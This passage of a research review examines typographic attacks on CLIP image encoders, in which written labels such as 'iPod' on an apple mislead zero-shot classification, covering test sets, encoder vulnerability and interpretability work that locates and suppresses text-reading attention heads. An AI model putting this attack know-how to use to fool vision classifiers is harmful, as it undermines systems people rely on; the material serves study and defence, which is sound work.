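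SCAM's results also provide a larger test of filtering. The OpenCLIP team trained the same ViT-B-16 design on several selections from CommonPool, a collection of web pairs. The model trained on the unfiltered pool chose the object 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the one trained on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP score. Two other filters, which kept pairs whose captions or images resembled ImageNet classes, gave 91.8% and 91.0%, so discarding data doesn't by itself make a model easier to fool. These results are good evidence that CLIP-score filtering increases the weakness, but less direct evidence about parrot captions, because the filter also changes the data in other ways.

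### Larger models, and models without captions

The small scale of Lin and colleagues' experiments is a further problem. Park and colleagues found that reading appeared after about 200 million training samples, which would take 67 passes through 3 million pairs or 17 passes through 12 million. They also tested 114 public models and found that reading emerged at around 40% accuracy on ImageNet. Among Lin and colleagues' 3- and 12-million-pair models, only the RN50 model trained without text passed 40%. Training on text-heavy data may, however, make reading appear earlier. The drawn-word scores may also reflect something cruder than reading, such as matching a few letter shapes, which would not be enough for the full sentences Park and colleagues used.

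None of the later studies here repeats the CoTR comparison at a larger scale, but two of them test whether a model needs captions at all. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images with the same ViT-B/16 design. DINO uses no captions and learns by comparing altered versions of the same image. The two encoders did about equally well on ImageNet with a linear probe (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). The researchers then connected each encoder to a language model and asked it questions about pictures. On two tests that require reading text, the CLIP version got 47.5% right and the DINO version got 40.0%, while the difference was small on most other tasks.

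So captions helped with reading even when the images were identical. But Liu and colleagues removed every caption, not just the parrot captions. And accuracy on documents and charts, which also contain text, was almost the same with captions (33.2%) as without them (33.1%).

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, found that much of this gap can be closed without captions. They trained CLIP and a newer version of DINO on the same 2 billion web images, using image encoders with about 2 billion parameters. On questions about text and charts, CLIP averaged 36.1% and DINO 26.8%. When they trained DINO only on the half of the images that contained text, it rose to 33.2%. With only the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents, it reached 40.4%, higher than CLIP. (CLIP had no such advantage from filtering, since they trained it only on the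 full collection.)

An image encoder can therefore learn to represent letters just by seeing many of them. But in these tests, Fan and colleagues trained a language model to interpret the encoder's output, so the encoder only had to preserve the letters in some usable form. CLIP has to give the picture of a word an embedding close to that of the typed word. It can't learn this from images alone, because they don't show where the text encoder puts "jar" or "iPod". CLIP therefore needs captions to learn this kind of reading, which is what lets a label change the answer in zero-shot classification.

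## What CLIP reads: letters, word meanings and misleading labels

To match a picture of the word "jar" with the typed word, CLIP needs some ability to recognize spellings, but it doesn't need to link the word to the object. Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model can match printed words with typed ones, and whether it also connects printed words with photographs of the things they name.

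### Recognizing spellings

The spelling test used pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters, each on a white background. CLIP had to match each picture to the right string out of 20,000, and then each string to the right picture.

| | Real words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the string for a picture | 76.4% | 61.8% |
| Picking the picture for a string | 91.5% | 79.2% |

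Guessing would succeed once in 20,000 tries. CLIP has almost certainly never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it can't have memorized them as whole shapes and must represent individual letters or short groups of letters.

But CLIP may not read every letter. There are 17,576 possible three-letter beginnings, so a random string shares its first three letters with only about one other string in the set. Only about one string in 23 shares its first four letters with another, so a model that read only those four letters would nearly always pick the right string. A stricter test would make CLIP choose between strings that differ by a single letter.

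CLIP did better on English words than on random strings, even though the words resemble each other more. Familiarity probably helps, but it could help either encoder. The typed word "house" appeared many times in the text encoder's training data, and "vfnpcd" probably never did, so the difference may come from the text encoder alone, even if the image encoder reads both equally well.

CLIP can also read words in photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues tested it on IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs. CLIP picked the right word 69.4% of the time from a list of 1,000, and 63.0% of the time from the 1,772 different words in the dataset.

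OpenAI had already published some reading tests in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover more kinds of text.

| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with a linear probe | Best known result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in photographs (IIIT5K, list of 1,000) | 90.0% | – | 98.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.0% | – | 96.4% |
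| Positive or negative sentence, drawn as an image (SST-2) | 67.9% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Hateful or harmless meme (area under the ROC curve) | 63.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The last row gives the probability that the model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50%.

CLIP was much worse at reading house numbers than words. We'd expect this if it learned to read from captions that repeat the text in the image, since few people mention the number when they caption a photograph of a house.

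The 90.0% on IIIT5K is well above Materzyńska and colleagues' 69.4%, probably because OpenAI reported a larger model. Results on the sentence test, where guessing would get about 50%, also differ between models. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023), which introduced the vision-language model KOSMOS-1, gives zero-shot accuracies of 59.6% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 64.0% for ViT-L/14. So ViT-B/32 can pick a printed word out of 20,000 but is only slightly better than guessing at telling whether a printed sentence is positive or negative.

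The zero-shot result may understate what the embedding contains, because that result depends on how well the captions for "positive" and "negative" are chosen. With a linear probe, OpenAI got 80.5%, about the same as the 80.0% of a simple text classifier that ignores word order. The embedding may therefore record roughly which words are in the picture and not much about how they fit together.

### Word length and frequency

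Lin and colleagues broke down the results of their drawn-word test by word length and frequency. Both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP gave higher scores to longer words, and slightly higher scores to rarer ones. These may be the same effect, since rare words tend to be longer.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the cause is the tokenizer, which splits typed text into pieces before the text encoder processes it. A long word may produce a more distinctive set of pieces than a short one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP reads the text better.

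Scores for two-word phrases gradually fell when the text was extremely long. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP may read word by word. But a long phrase has to fit into a picture of the same size, so CLIP may just have had trouble reading the smaller letters.

### From the printed word to the thing it names

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP connects printed words with their meanings by using only its image encoder. They made an image of each class's written name and compared its embedding with those of ordinary photographs. A photograph of a playground counted as correctly classified if its closest match was the image of the word "playground".

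| | Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the class names | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Typed class names, as in normal zero-shot classification | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Guessing | 0.27% | 0.1% |

(The paper's table seems to have the two guessing rates the wrong way round.)

The image encoder did more than fifty times better than chance on scenes and about a hundred times better than chance on ImageNet, so it puts a printed word closer to photographs of what the word names. This connection is much weaker than the one between photographs and typed names, especially on ImageNet.

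Some of the matches may not involve meaning. A photograph of a bakery may include a sign that says "bakery", and CLIP can then match one printed word with another. Repeating the test with the text in the photographs painted out would check this.

### A test from psychology

People are also influenced by words printed on pictures. They take longer to name a picture of a dog if it has the word "piano" on it, and a word with a related meaning, such as "cat", slows them down more. Psychologists call this picture-word interference, and most explain it by assuming that a printed word and a picture activate the same representation of meaning.

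Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues adapted this test for CLIP in *Language-biased image classification* (2022). They wrote each of 150 words across the middle of each of 274 photographs, in red letters with a white border, which made 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones such as "dog". ViT-B/32 then chose a broad or a specific category for each image. The table shows how often adding a word to a photograph changed CLIP's answer.

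| | Choosing a broad category | Choosing a specific category |
|---|---|---|
| Broad word on the image | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific word on the image | 28.3% | 74.0% |

When the printed word was one of the possible answers, CLIP changed its answer most of the time, and over 90% of the new answers were the printed word. CLIP can match the printed word to that answer by recognizing the spelling alone.

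The other two cases provide more evidence about meaning. Suppose the image has "dog" written on it and CLIP must choose among the twelve broad categories. When a specific word changed CLIP's choice of broad category, the new choice was the printed word's category 36.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice. CLIP therefore seems to connect "dog" with "animal", but this connection could come from the text encoder. If the image encoder puts the printed "dog" near the typed "dog", and the text encoder puts "dog" near "animal", the image encoder doesn't need to represent what the word means.

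Many of the changed answers may have little to do with meaning, because large red letters in the middle of a photograph seem to affect CLIP's answers whatever they spell. Only about 10% of the images (28.3% × 36.3%) moved to the category of the printed word. On the same photographs, nonsense words also changed answers, 26.6% of them for "atipol", 28.5% for "alipil" and 18.3% for "mzwxnmsczp", compared with 57.7% for "animal".

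Lemesle and colleagues then checked whether related words interfere more, as they do in people. They compared the printed word with CLIP's original answer, using word vectors to measure how similarly the two are used. The similarity was about the same whether or not CLIP had changed its answer. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. They also found that adding a word made the embeddings of all the photographs more alike, but writing "animal" had no special effect on the photographs of animals. They concluded that the image encoder represents printed words and pictures separately.

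This conclusion seems too strong, given that CLIP can match pictures of words with photographs far better than chance. Materzyńska and colleagues' test can detect a weak connection, because the right word only has to score slightly higher than the others. Lemesle and colleagues looked for a connection strong enough to affect how often a word changes the answer. When a word already changes 93% of answers, a related word can't raise that rate much. The two results are compatible if CLIP connects printed words strongly with their spelling and weakly with the things they name.

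Related words do seem to matter in some newer systems. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) reports that vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, are more easily misled by the name of a class similar to the right one than by the name of a random class. In *QuISE* (2026), changing the meaning of the misleading text affected two such models more than blurring, rotating or shrinking it did. However, the changes of meaning included deleting the text, and in both studies the effect of meaning might come from the language model rather than the image encoder.

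Lemesle and colleagues also tested the objection that CLIP has no good answer to choose when a picture contains both an object and a word. They rewrote the captions so that each one mentioned the printed word as well as a possible object. With specific words and specific categories, the share of changed answers fell from 74.0% to 34.9%, which is not much higher than the rate for nonsense strings. So a large part of the effect comes from captions that leave out the word, which fits the example of the apple labelled "iPod". Rewriting the captions is hard to use as a defence, though, because it requires knowing what the label says beforehand.

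### Test sets for misleading labels

Researchers who want to know how easily a label misleads CLIP, or whether a defence works, mostly use four sets of real photographs.

| Test set | Photographs | Objects | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

Materzyńska and colleagues made the Disentangling set, which later papers name after the title of the original paper. CLIP identified the object in 49.4% of its photographs. The set has only eight misleading words, so a defence could do well on it by handling those eight and still fail on others. A figure caption in the original paper gives the set's size as 200 images, while Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, count 171 images in 19 categories. Both 180 images of 20 objects and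 171 images of 19 objects work out to nine photographs per object, so Azuma and Matsui's copy may lack one object.

The PAINT photographs come from *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), which used them to test whether a defence trained on software-added text also works on real labels. They are more varied, but there are only 110 of them, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Many published differences between methods on this set could therefore be due to chance.

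Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100 because they considered the two older sets too small. In the PAINT test, the model chooses between the object and the word on its label, so guessing gets 50%. Azuma and Matsui instead let it choose among all the objects and label words in the set. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 got 47.2% on RTA-100 this way, and *SCAM* reports 51.4% for the same model with only two choices. Since the extra choices made so little difference, most of CLIP's mistakes must come from choosing the word on the label.

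Software can produce much larger test sets. Azuma and Matsui followed the PAINT procedure, which writes the name of a wrong class at a random place in the picture, in one of three fonts and eight colors, with letters 20 to 40 points high. When they did this to the test images of ten standard datasets, the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. Their training images came from ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes that other researchers also use for such tests.

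Text written this way often looks pasted on. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add more varied text to ImageNet-100 pictures. Five OpenCLIP models averaged 57.7% on the edited pictures, compared with 81.5% on unaltered ones. The comparison is only approximate, because the two sets came from different versions of ImageNet-100. An editing model may also change other parts of a picture when it adds a word.

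SCAM is the most careful of these sets. Nine people took the photographs with nine different phones and wrote the words on the sticky notes by hand. For the control version, the team painted over the writing in the color of the note, leaving a blank note in the picture. For a third version, they added the same words back in a standard computer font. Comparing a model's accuracy on the three versions separates the effect of the word from the effect of the note.

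The computer font lowered the average accuracy of the 99 encoders by 36 percentage points, and the handwriting lowered it by 26. Among the encoders that did well on the control version, either both kinds of writing misled the model or neither did for about 85% of the photographs. In nearly all the other cases, only the computer font misled the model, perhaps because it is easier to read. Tests with software-added text are therefore a good guide to which pictures will mislead a model, but they may exaggerate how often handwriting does so.

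SCAM has limits too. It includes only English words on sticky notes, and those words are unrelated to the object, so the dataset can't show whether related words mislead CLIP more.

### Which encoders are easiest to mislead

OpenAI's models did worst on SCAM. Eight of the nine chose the written word more often than the object, which no other encoder among the 99 did. The largest ResNet had the lowest accuracy, 32.0%, and ViT-L-14-336, the image encoder in many vision-language models, got 33.9%. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6%, compared with 35.8% for its ResNets.

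It isn't clear why. Filtering by CLIP score can't be the reason, since OpenAI had no earlier CLIP model to filter with.

SigLIP models scored between 81% and 90%. Their loss treats each image–caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch, but their training data also differed from CLIP's. The SCAM team tried to control for this by comparing two pairs of models that it lists under the same training data. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but nearly all of that difference comes from the larger pair, since the smaller models scored 77.7% and 76.7%. The best SigLIP results came from multilingual versions, which may be less sensitive to English words in particular.

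Across all 99 encoders, the number of parameters made no noticeable difference. Patch size seems to matter more. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are nearly the same network, but ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into patches half as wide and can presumably make out smaller letters. SCAM allows this comparison for six large training sets, and for five of them the model with smaller patches was easier to mislead. With OpenAI's data, accuracy fell from 60.8% for ViT-B/32 to 39.7% for ViT-B/16. The exception was LAION-400M, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.9%.

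Longer training also seems to make the problem worse. ViT-g-14 scored 69.3% after training on 12 billion samples from LAION-2B, and 61.9% after 34 billion. ViT-B/32 models trained on 128 million samples scored about 90% with or without the misleading words, probably because they can't read them. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that reading appears after about 200 million samples. A high score on SCAM therefore doesn't show that a model can tell a word from an object.

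Larger sticky notes misled the encoders more often, as one would expect.

SCAM also tested vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, and larger language models did seem to help. The LLaVA models all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which scored 33.9% by itself. LLaVA scored about 58% with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 84.9% with 34 billion, so the encoder must pass on enough information to identify most of the objects, even when its own embedding is closer to the word. GPT-4o did best, at 96.8%. Size isn't the only factor, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 71.0%.

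## Which layers, attention heads and neurons carry the text

Removing CLIP's ability to read without harming its object recognition depends on whether separate parts of the image encoder handle words and objects. The first researchers to examine CLIP's internals found units that respond to both.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

A neuron in a network is a single number that rises when the input contains a certain pattern. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a "Spider-Man" neuron, which Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov discovered while looking through the images that most activated the neurons of OpenAI's ResNet models. The neuron responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The paper compares multimodal neurons like this one to neurons in the human brain, including a well-known one, reported in 2005, that responded to the actress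 Halle Berry.

Goh said that most of CLIP's neurons show signs of being multimodal (Axios, *Seeing like an AI*, 2021). According to OpenAI's announcement, images of text can often control how strongly a neuron responds.

Switching off the Spider-Man neuron would presumably affect how CLIP processes pictures of the hero as well as the written word. But a neuron late in the network may only combine information that earlier parts have processed separately, so the existence of multimodal neurons doesn't rule out parts that deal only with text. Later researchers looked for such parts in vision transformers.

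### Splitting the embedding into contributions

A vision transformer's class token is a running sum, so one can convert each term into the embedding space separately. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to split the image embedding into contributions from single heads and MLP blocks. Each contribution is a vector in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can compare it with a caption's embedding.

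Replacing a term with its average over many images removes whatever distinguishes one image from another, so the resulting drop in accuracy shows how much the term matters. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three percentage points in three OpenCLIP models, and replacing the attention terms of the early layers also made little difference. Accuracy fell sharply only with the replacement of the last four attention layers.

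In ViT-L-14, those four layers contain 64 heads. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head with an algorithm called TextSpan, which starts from a large pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT. TextSpan picks the description whose text embedding accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that embedding's direction from the output, and repeats.

For head 8 of layer 22, the first five descriptions were "A photo with the letter V" and the same phrase with F, D, T and X. The researchers named it the "Letters" head. (They number the layers from 0, so layer 22 is the second to last of 24.) Other heads in the same layer got descriptions of animals, colors or shapes. TextSpan can only choose descriptions from its pool, so we can't tell from the label whether the head represents single letters or whole words.

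These contributions are direct effects, so they leave out what a head or MLP block does by changing the input of later layers. For example, a head in the middle of the network could copy a word into the class token, and later layers could then turn the word into something that affects the embedding. The head's direct effect might be close to zero even though the attack depended on it.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, covers one kind of indirect effect, the influence of MLP neurons on the embedding through later attention layers. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, only neurons in fairly late layers had a significant effect of this kind. Each neuron significantly affected less than 2% of the images, always in roughly the same direction in the embedding. If neurons that respond to writing follow this pattern, each of them matters for few pictures.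 Removing CLIP's ability to read by targeting individual neurons would then mean finding a great many of them, whereas attention heads are fewer and easier to search.

### The layer where the word arrives

Hufe and colleagues first examined the layers of OpenCLIP models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, which has over a billion parameters. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each ImageNet-100 picture. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other the written word.

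The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, its accuracy was above 99% in every model.

However, the probes used only the class token, so the abrupt rise shows when the word arrives there. CLIP may have recognized much of the word earlier, in the patch tokens where the letters start out, before any head copied it to the class token. The probe also had to distinguish only 100 words, so a few letters of each could have been enough.

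Hufe and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy before and after each block. Accuracy consistently rose after attention blocks, the only blocks that can bring information from the patches into the class token, and tended to fall after MLP blocks. To investigate, they counted the principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to account for 95% of the variance in the class token. In ViT-B, this number also tended to rise after attention blocks and fall after MLP blocks, most clearly in layers 3 to 7.

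They conclude that the MLP blocks compress or discard information, but the linear probe's accuracy rose after the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 11 and fell sharply after the attention block in layer 11. A drop in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that information is gone, because the block may have rearranged it into a form that a linear classifier can't use.

### Measuring attention to text

To find the heads that bring the word in, Hufe and colleagues used 10,000 photographs that contained little text to begin with. They added text at the bottom center of each, in the area covered by the two lowest rows of patches. For every head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches went to those two rows. Let $A_t(x)$ be the attention weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$. The typographic attention score of a head is

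$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

The formula excludes the attention that the class token gives to itself. It adds up the shares for all images, and dividing by the number of images would give an average without changing the order of the heads. ViT-B/16 has 14 rows of patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the patches would give one seventh of it to the text rows.

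Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy started to rise quickly only after the layers that contain these heads. The larger models showed a similar relationship.

Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends mostly to the bottom of any picture would also score highly. Comparing the scores with those for the same photographs without text would correct for this.

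There is better evidence for one head, head 5 of layer 6, which had the highest score in ViT-B. Hufe and colleagues measured how much attention it gave to all the patches together, rather than to the class token, on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without an added word. This time they put the words in random places, so a preference for the bottom of the picture couldn't explain the result. The head gave more attention to the patches when a picture had a word on it. The total attention to patches was enough to distinguish the two kinds of picture with an area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) of 0.887, where guessing would get 0.5.

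Some of the apparent mistakes were correct detections of text already in the pictures. The unaltered pictures fell into two groups, one with low values and one with high values, and the researchers found watermarks, copyright tags and other text in the second group. A linear classifier trained on the same task scored a perfect 1.0, but it had learned to recognize the added text specifically and classified many pictures with text of their own as having none.

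A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that specializes in text has to attend to something even when the picture contains no text. Hufe and colleagues suggest that head 5 then attends to the class token, which serves as an "attention sink". The head would then copy little from the patches.

### Moving attention between the patches and the class token

If this is right, forcing the attention of such heads onto the class token should protect CLIP from a misleading word. Hufe and colleagues tested this on a small set of text-reading heads, which they had chosen partly by their attention scores. They set the class token's attention to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and rescaled the attention to the patches so that the total was still 1:

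$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\;\alpha,\;\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_{\text{patches}}}{\sum_t A_t}\;\right]$$

Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to patches with text and 0.3 to the other patches. With $\alpha=0.5$, the text patches get 0.33 and the others 0.17. With $\alpha=1$, all the patches get nothing, so the head can't copy any letters from them.

The attack became less effective as $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Since the experiment changed only the attention of these heads, it shows that they help cause the error, which neither the probes nor the attention scores could show.

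The caption of the figure for this experiment in *Dyslexify* says that raising $\alpha$ increases attention to the patches and strengthens reading, the opposite of what the formula and the main text say. The formula is clear, and a later experiment supports it. When Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in five OpenCLIP models, the text interfered most at 0 and least at 1.

### Random directions within a head

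An attention head can give a text patch a high weight but copy something other than the text, such as the color of a sticky note. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that takes the copied content into account.

Let $A_j$ be the attention that the class token gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ the vector that the head would copy from it. The head's output is the weighted average $o=\sum_j A_j v_j$. Now choose a direction $u$ in the head's output space and ask how far the output points that way. The attribution of token $j$ is the rate at which this quantity changes when the head attends slightly more to $j$. More precisely, it is the derivative with respect to the attention score before normalization, and it works out as

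$$a_j(u)=A_j\left(v_j\cdot u-o\cdot u\right)$$

A token gets a large attribution if the head attends to it and its content points further in direction $u$ than the attention-weighted average does. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a text patch and 0.4 to a background patch. If $v_j\cdot u$ is 2 for the text and 0 for the background, the average is 1.2, and the text patch's attribution is 0.6 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.48. If $v_j\cdot u$ is 1 for both patches, the text patch's attribution is zero, although it still gets 60% of the attention.

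Liu and colleagues write words along one edge of each picture, so they know which patches contain text. They average the positive attributions over the text patches, giving $m_{\text{text}}$, and over the remaining patches, giving $m_{\text{other}}$. The normalized Text Attribution Score is

$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}}+m_{\text{other}}}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value means the text patches contribute more than the other patches. Computing it requires no class labels.

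Unusually, they choose the directions at random, drawing 16 times as many as the space has dimensions, and average the results for each head. They compare this to a lottery. If a head represents text along some direction, a large enough random sample is likely to include a direction close enough to respond mainly to the text. The odds are better within a single head than in the whole residual stream, because a head's space has fewer dimensions and fewer unrelated concepts that could interfere.

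This argument explains why some of the directions should work, but the method uses the average over all of them. For a random direction, the expected positive part of $a_j(u)$ is proportional to

$$A_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert$$

This is the attention to a patch multiplied by how much its content differs from the head's average output. The match isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues normalize the score for each direction before averaging. But the ranking probably depends mostly on these two quantities, and not on drawing a particularly good direction by chance. That would also explain why the scores barely depend on the random draw once there are about eight directions per dimension. The score is still an improvement on attention alone, but we can't tell from it whether the head is copying a word.

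Scoring the heads of ViT-B/16 took only 7.5 seconds on one graphics processor, using 1,280 images. The researchers count a head as text-reading if its score is far enough above the mean for its layer, so the number of text-reading heads depends on the threshold. In ViT-H/14, they found 24 with a threshold of half a standard deviation, 15 with one and 4 with two. Text-reading heads were spread fairly evenly over the second half of ViT-B/16, whereas ViT-H/14 had none that stood out between layers 22 and 26. The researchers suggest that the difference in size may be the reason, but this comparison covers only two models.

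### A dictionary for each head

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. To learn them, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one recognizable thing, such as Siamese cats or the lettering on labels.

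Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues had earlier applied sparse autoencoders to the output of whole CLIP layers in *From What to How* (2025). Liu and colleagues object that a feature learned this way can mix contributions from several heads. They therefore gave each head its own encoder, with 16 times as many features as the head has dimensions, and kept only the 128 strongest features in a layer for each input. They trained a shared decoder to predict the attention block's output from those features.

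They scored the features in two ways. The first is the Text Attribution Score, with the feature's own direction in place of a random one. The second, the Clarity Score, requires no added text. It takes the $N$ images that activate a feature most and averages the cosine similarities between their CLIP embeddings $e_i$:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

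A feature for Siamese cats has a high Clarity Score because the images that activate it all show similar cats. A feature for lettering responds to product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little else in common, so its score is low. In ViT-B/16, the two features with the highest text attribution came from heads 7 and 8 of layer 10. Both had an nTAS of 0.92, and their Clarity Scores were 0.23 and 0.27. Two object features from head 4 of the same layer had nTAS values of 0.07 and 0.08 and Clarity Scores of 0.70 and 0.72.

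If both scores pick out text-reading heads, they should be negatively correlated when averaged over each head's features. They were negatively correlated in all 29 layers in the last fifth of the five models. If each layer were equally likely to have a positive or negative correlation, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500 million, although the researchers point out that layers of the same model aren't independent. The earliest layers showed no consistent relationship.

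The Clarity Score uses CLIP to measure how similar images are, and CLIP rates images with the same word on them as similar, so a feature that responds to one particular word could look like an object feature. Liu and colleagues tested this by writing words from a set of only five on their images. In ViT-B/16, the correlation between the Clarity Score ranking and the heads' measured effect on attacks fell from 0.61 to 0.17. In ViT-H/14 it fell from 0.28 to zero. When they compared the same images with DINOv2, a model trained without captions, the correlations rose back to 0.59 and 0.28. The features therefore still contained the information, and the drop came from using CLIP's embeddings to measure similarity.

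### Do the methods find the same heads?

The studies of vision transformers agree that attention brings information about written words into the class token, mostly in the second half of the network, and that a minority of heads carry much of it. They agree less about which heads these are.

In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues' best candidate is head 5 of layer 6. Liu and colleagues couldn't have chosen it because they only switched off heads from the last fifth of the network, roughly layers 10 and 11 in ViT-B/16. Yet in both studies, suppressing the chosen heads made CLIP harder to mislead. The earlier head may bring in the word and later heads build on it, or different heads may carry overlapping information. Either way, both lists are probably incomplete.

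Gandelsman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both studied versions of ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, so we can also compare their results for individual heads. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled head 6 of layer 22 "Animals", and Liu and colleagues take an example of an object feature from the head with the same number. Liu and colleagues' two examples of text features come from head 13 of layer 23, not from the "Letters" head. But these are only the highest-scoring features, so the "Letters" head may well be on their list too.

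Liu and colleagues checked this more systematically. They suppressed one late head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this improved object recognition on pictures with misleading words. The table shows how well several scores reproduced this ranking, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Score used to rank the heads | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, one dictionary per head | 0.71 | 0.40 |
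| Clarity Score, one dictionary for the whole layer | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Text Attribution Score, one dictionary per head | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text Attribution Score, one dictionary for the whole layer | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Text attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The match is moderate in the small model and weak in the large one. Separate dictionaries clearly improve the Clarity Score but not the Text Attribution Score, on which attribution without any dictionary does better. A dictionary therefore seems worth training to examine individual features, or when there are no pictures with text in known places, but not just to rank heads by attribution.

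The measured ranking is an imperfect standard. If two heads carry the same word, suppressing either one alone may change little, so both will seem unimportant. This could be more common in larger models, which have more heads, and might explain part of the weaker match for ViT-H/14. The comparison also leaves out Hufe and colleagues' attention score, so it doesn't show whether that score does better or worse.

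### Do text-reading heads only read?

The Text Attribution Score detects heads that respond to anything that looks like writing, readable or not, so a high-ranking head doesn't necessarily represent words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words on their images with scrambled letter shapes, the score ranked the heads in ViT-B/16 almost exactly as before. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14.

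The features within these heads seem to be more specific. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most. This suggests that the heads attend to all kinds of writing and represent different words with different features. Different heads may also specialize in different words. In one example, head 7 of layer 10 responded to the word "cauliflower" but not to "pot", and head 11 of layer 11 covered "pot" better than "cauliflower". But this is based on two pictures, and the words also differed in style and position.

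Some of the heads also respond to things other than text. In ViT-B/16, a plain colored or blank strip along the edge of the picture predicted which heads matter almost as well as a strip with words (a correlation of about 0.55, compared with 0.57), so some of its supposed text-reading heads may attend to borders. In ViT-H/14, strips without words were much worse predictors than strips with words, so its heads seem to respond more specifically to text.

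Gandelsman and colleagues' "Counting" head may also respond to both text and objects. Its descriptions include "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3". If the second refers to a printed numeral, the head connects written numbers with quantities of objects, much as the Spider-Man neuron connects a word with a character. Switching the head off to stop CLIP reading numbers could also make CLIP worse at counting.

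Liu and colleagues claim in their introduction that the features of individual heads are overwhelmingly of one type, either text or objects. But their procedure classifies only the heads with the most extreme scores, and some of the heads in between could be mixed.

The selected heads seem to matter little for recognizing objects. Suppressing those chosen by Clarity Score lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures by at most 3.3 percentage points, while suppressing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model. But ImageNet-100 tests only objects and animals, so these results may not reveal whether a selected head does more than read text, such as helping CLIP recognize logos or count.

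These heads also don't account for all of the reading. After Hufe and colleagues switched off eight heads in ViT-B, its accuracy at matching photographed words to a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The remaining heads must carry enough information about the letters to get a quarter of the words right.

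## Separating words from pictures in the embedding

Switching off CLIP's text-reading heads requires finding them first. Materzyńska and colleagues instead left the network unchanged and separated words from objects in the final embedding. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach can show that the two are separable, but not which units are responsible for each.

### Training a projection

Materzyńska and colleagues used a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows and 512 columns to project each embedding $v$ to a shorter vector $Wv$ of $k$ numbers. They applied the same matrix to image and caption embeddings and compared the shorter vectors by cosine similarity, as usual.

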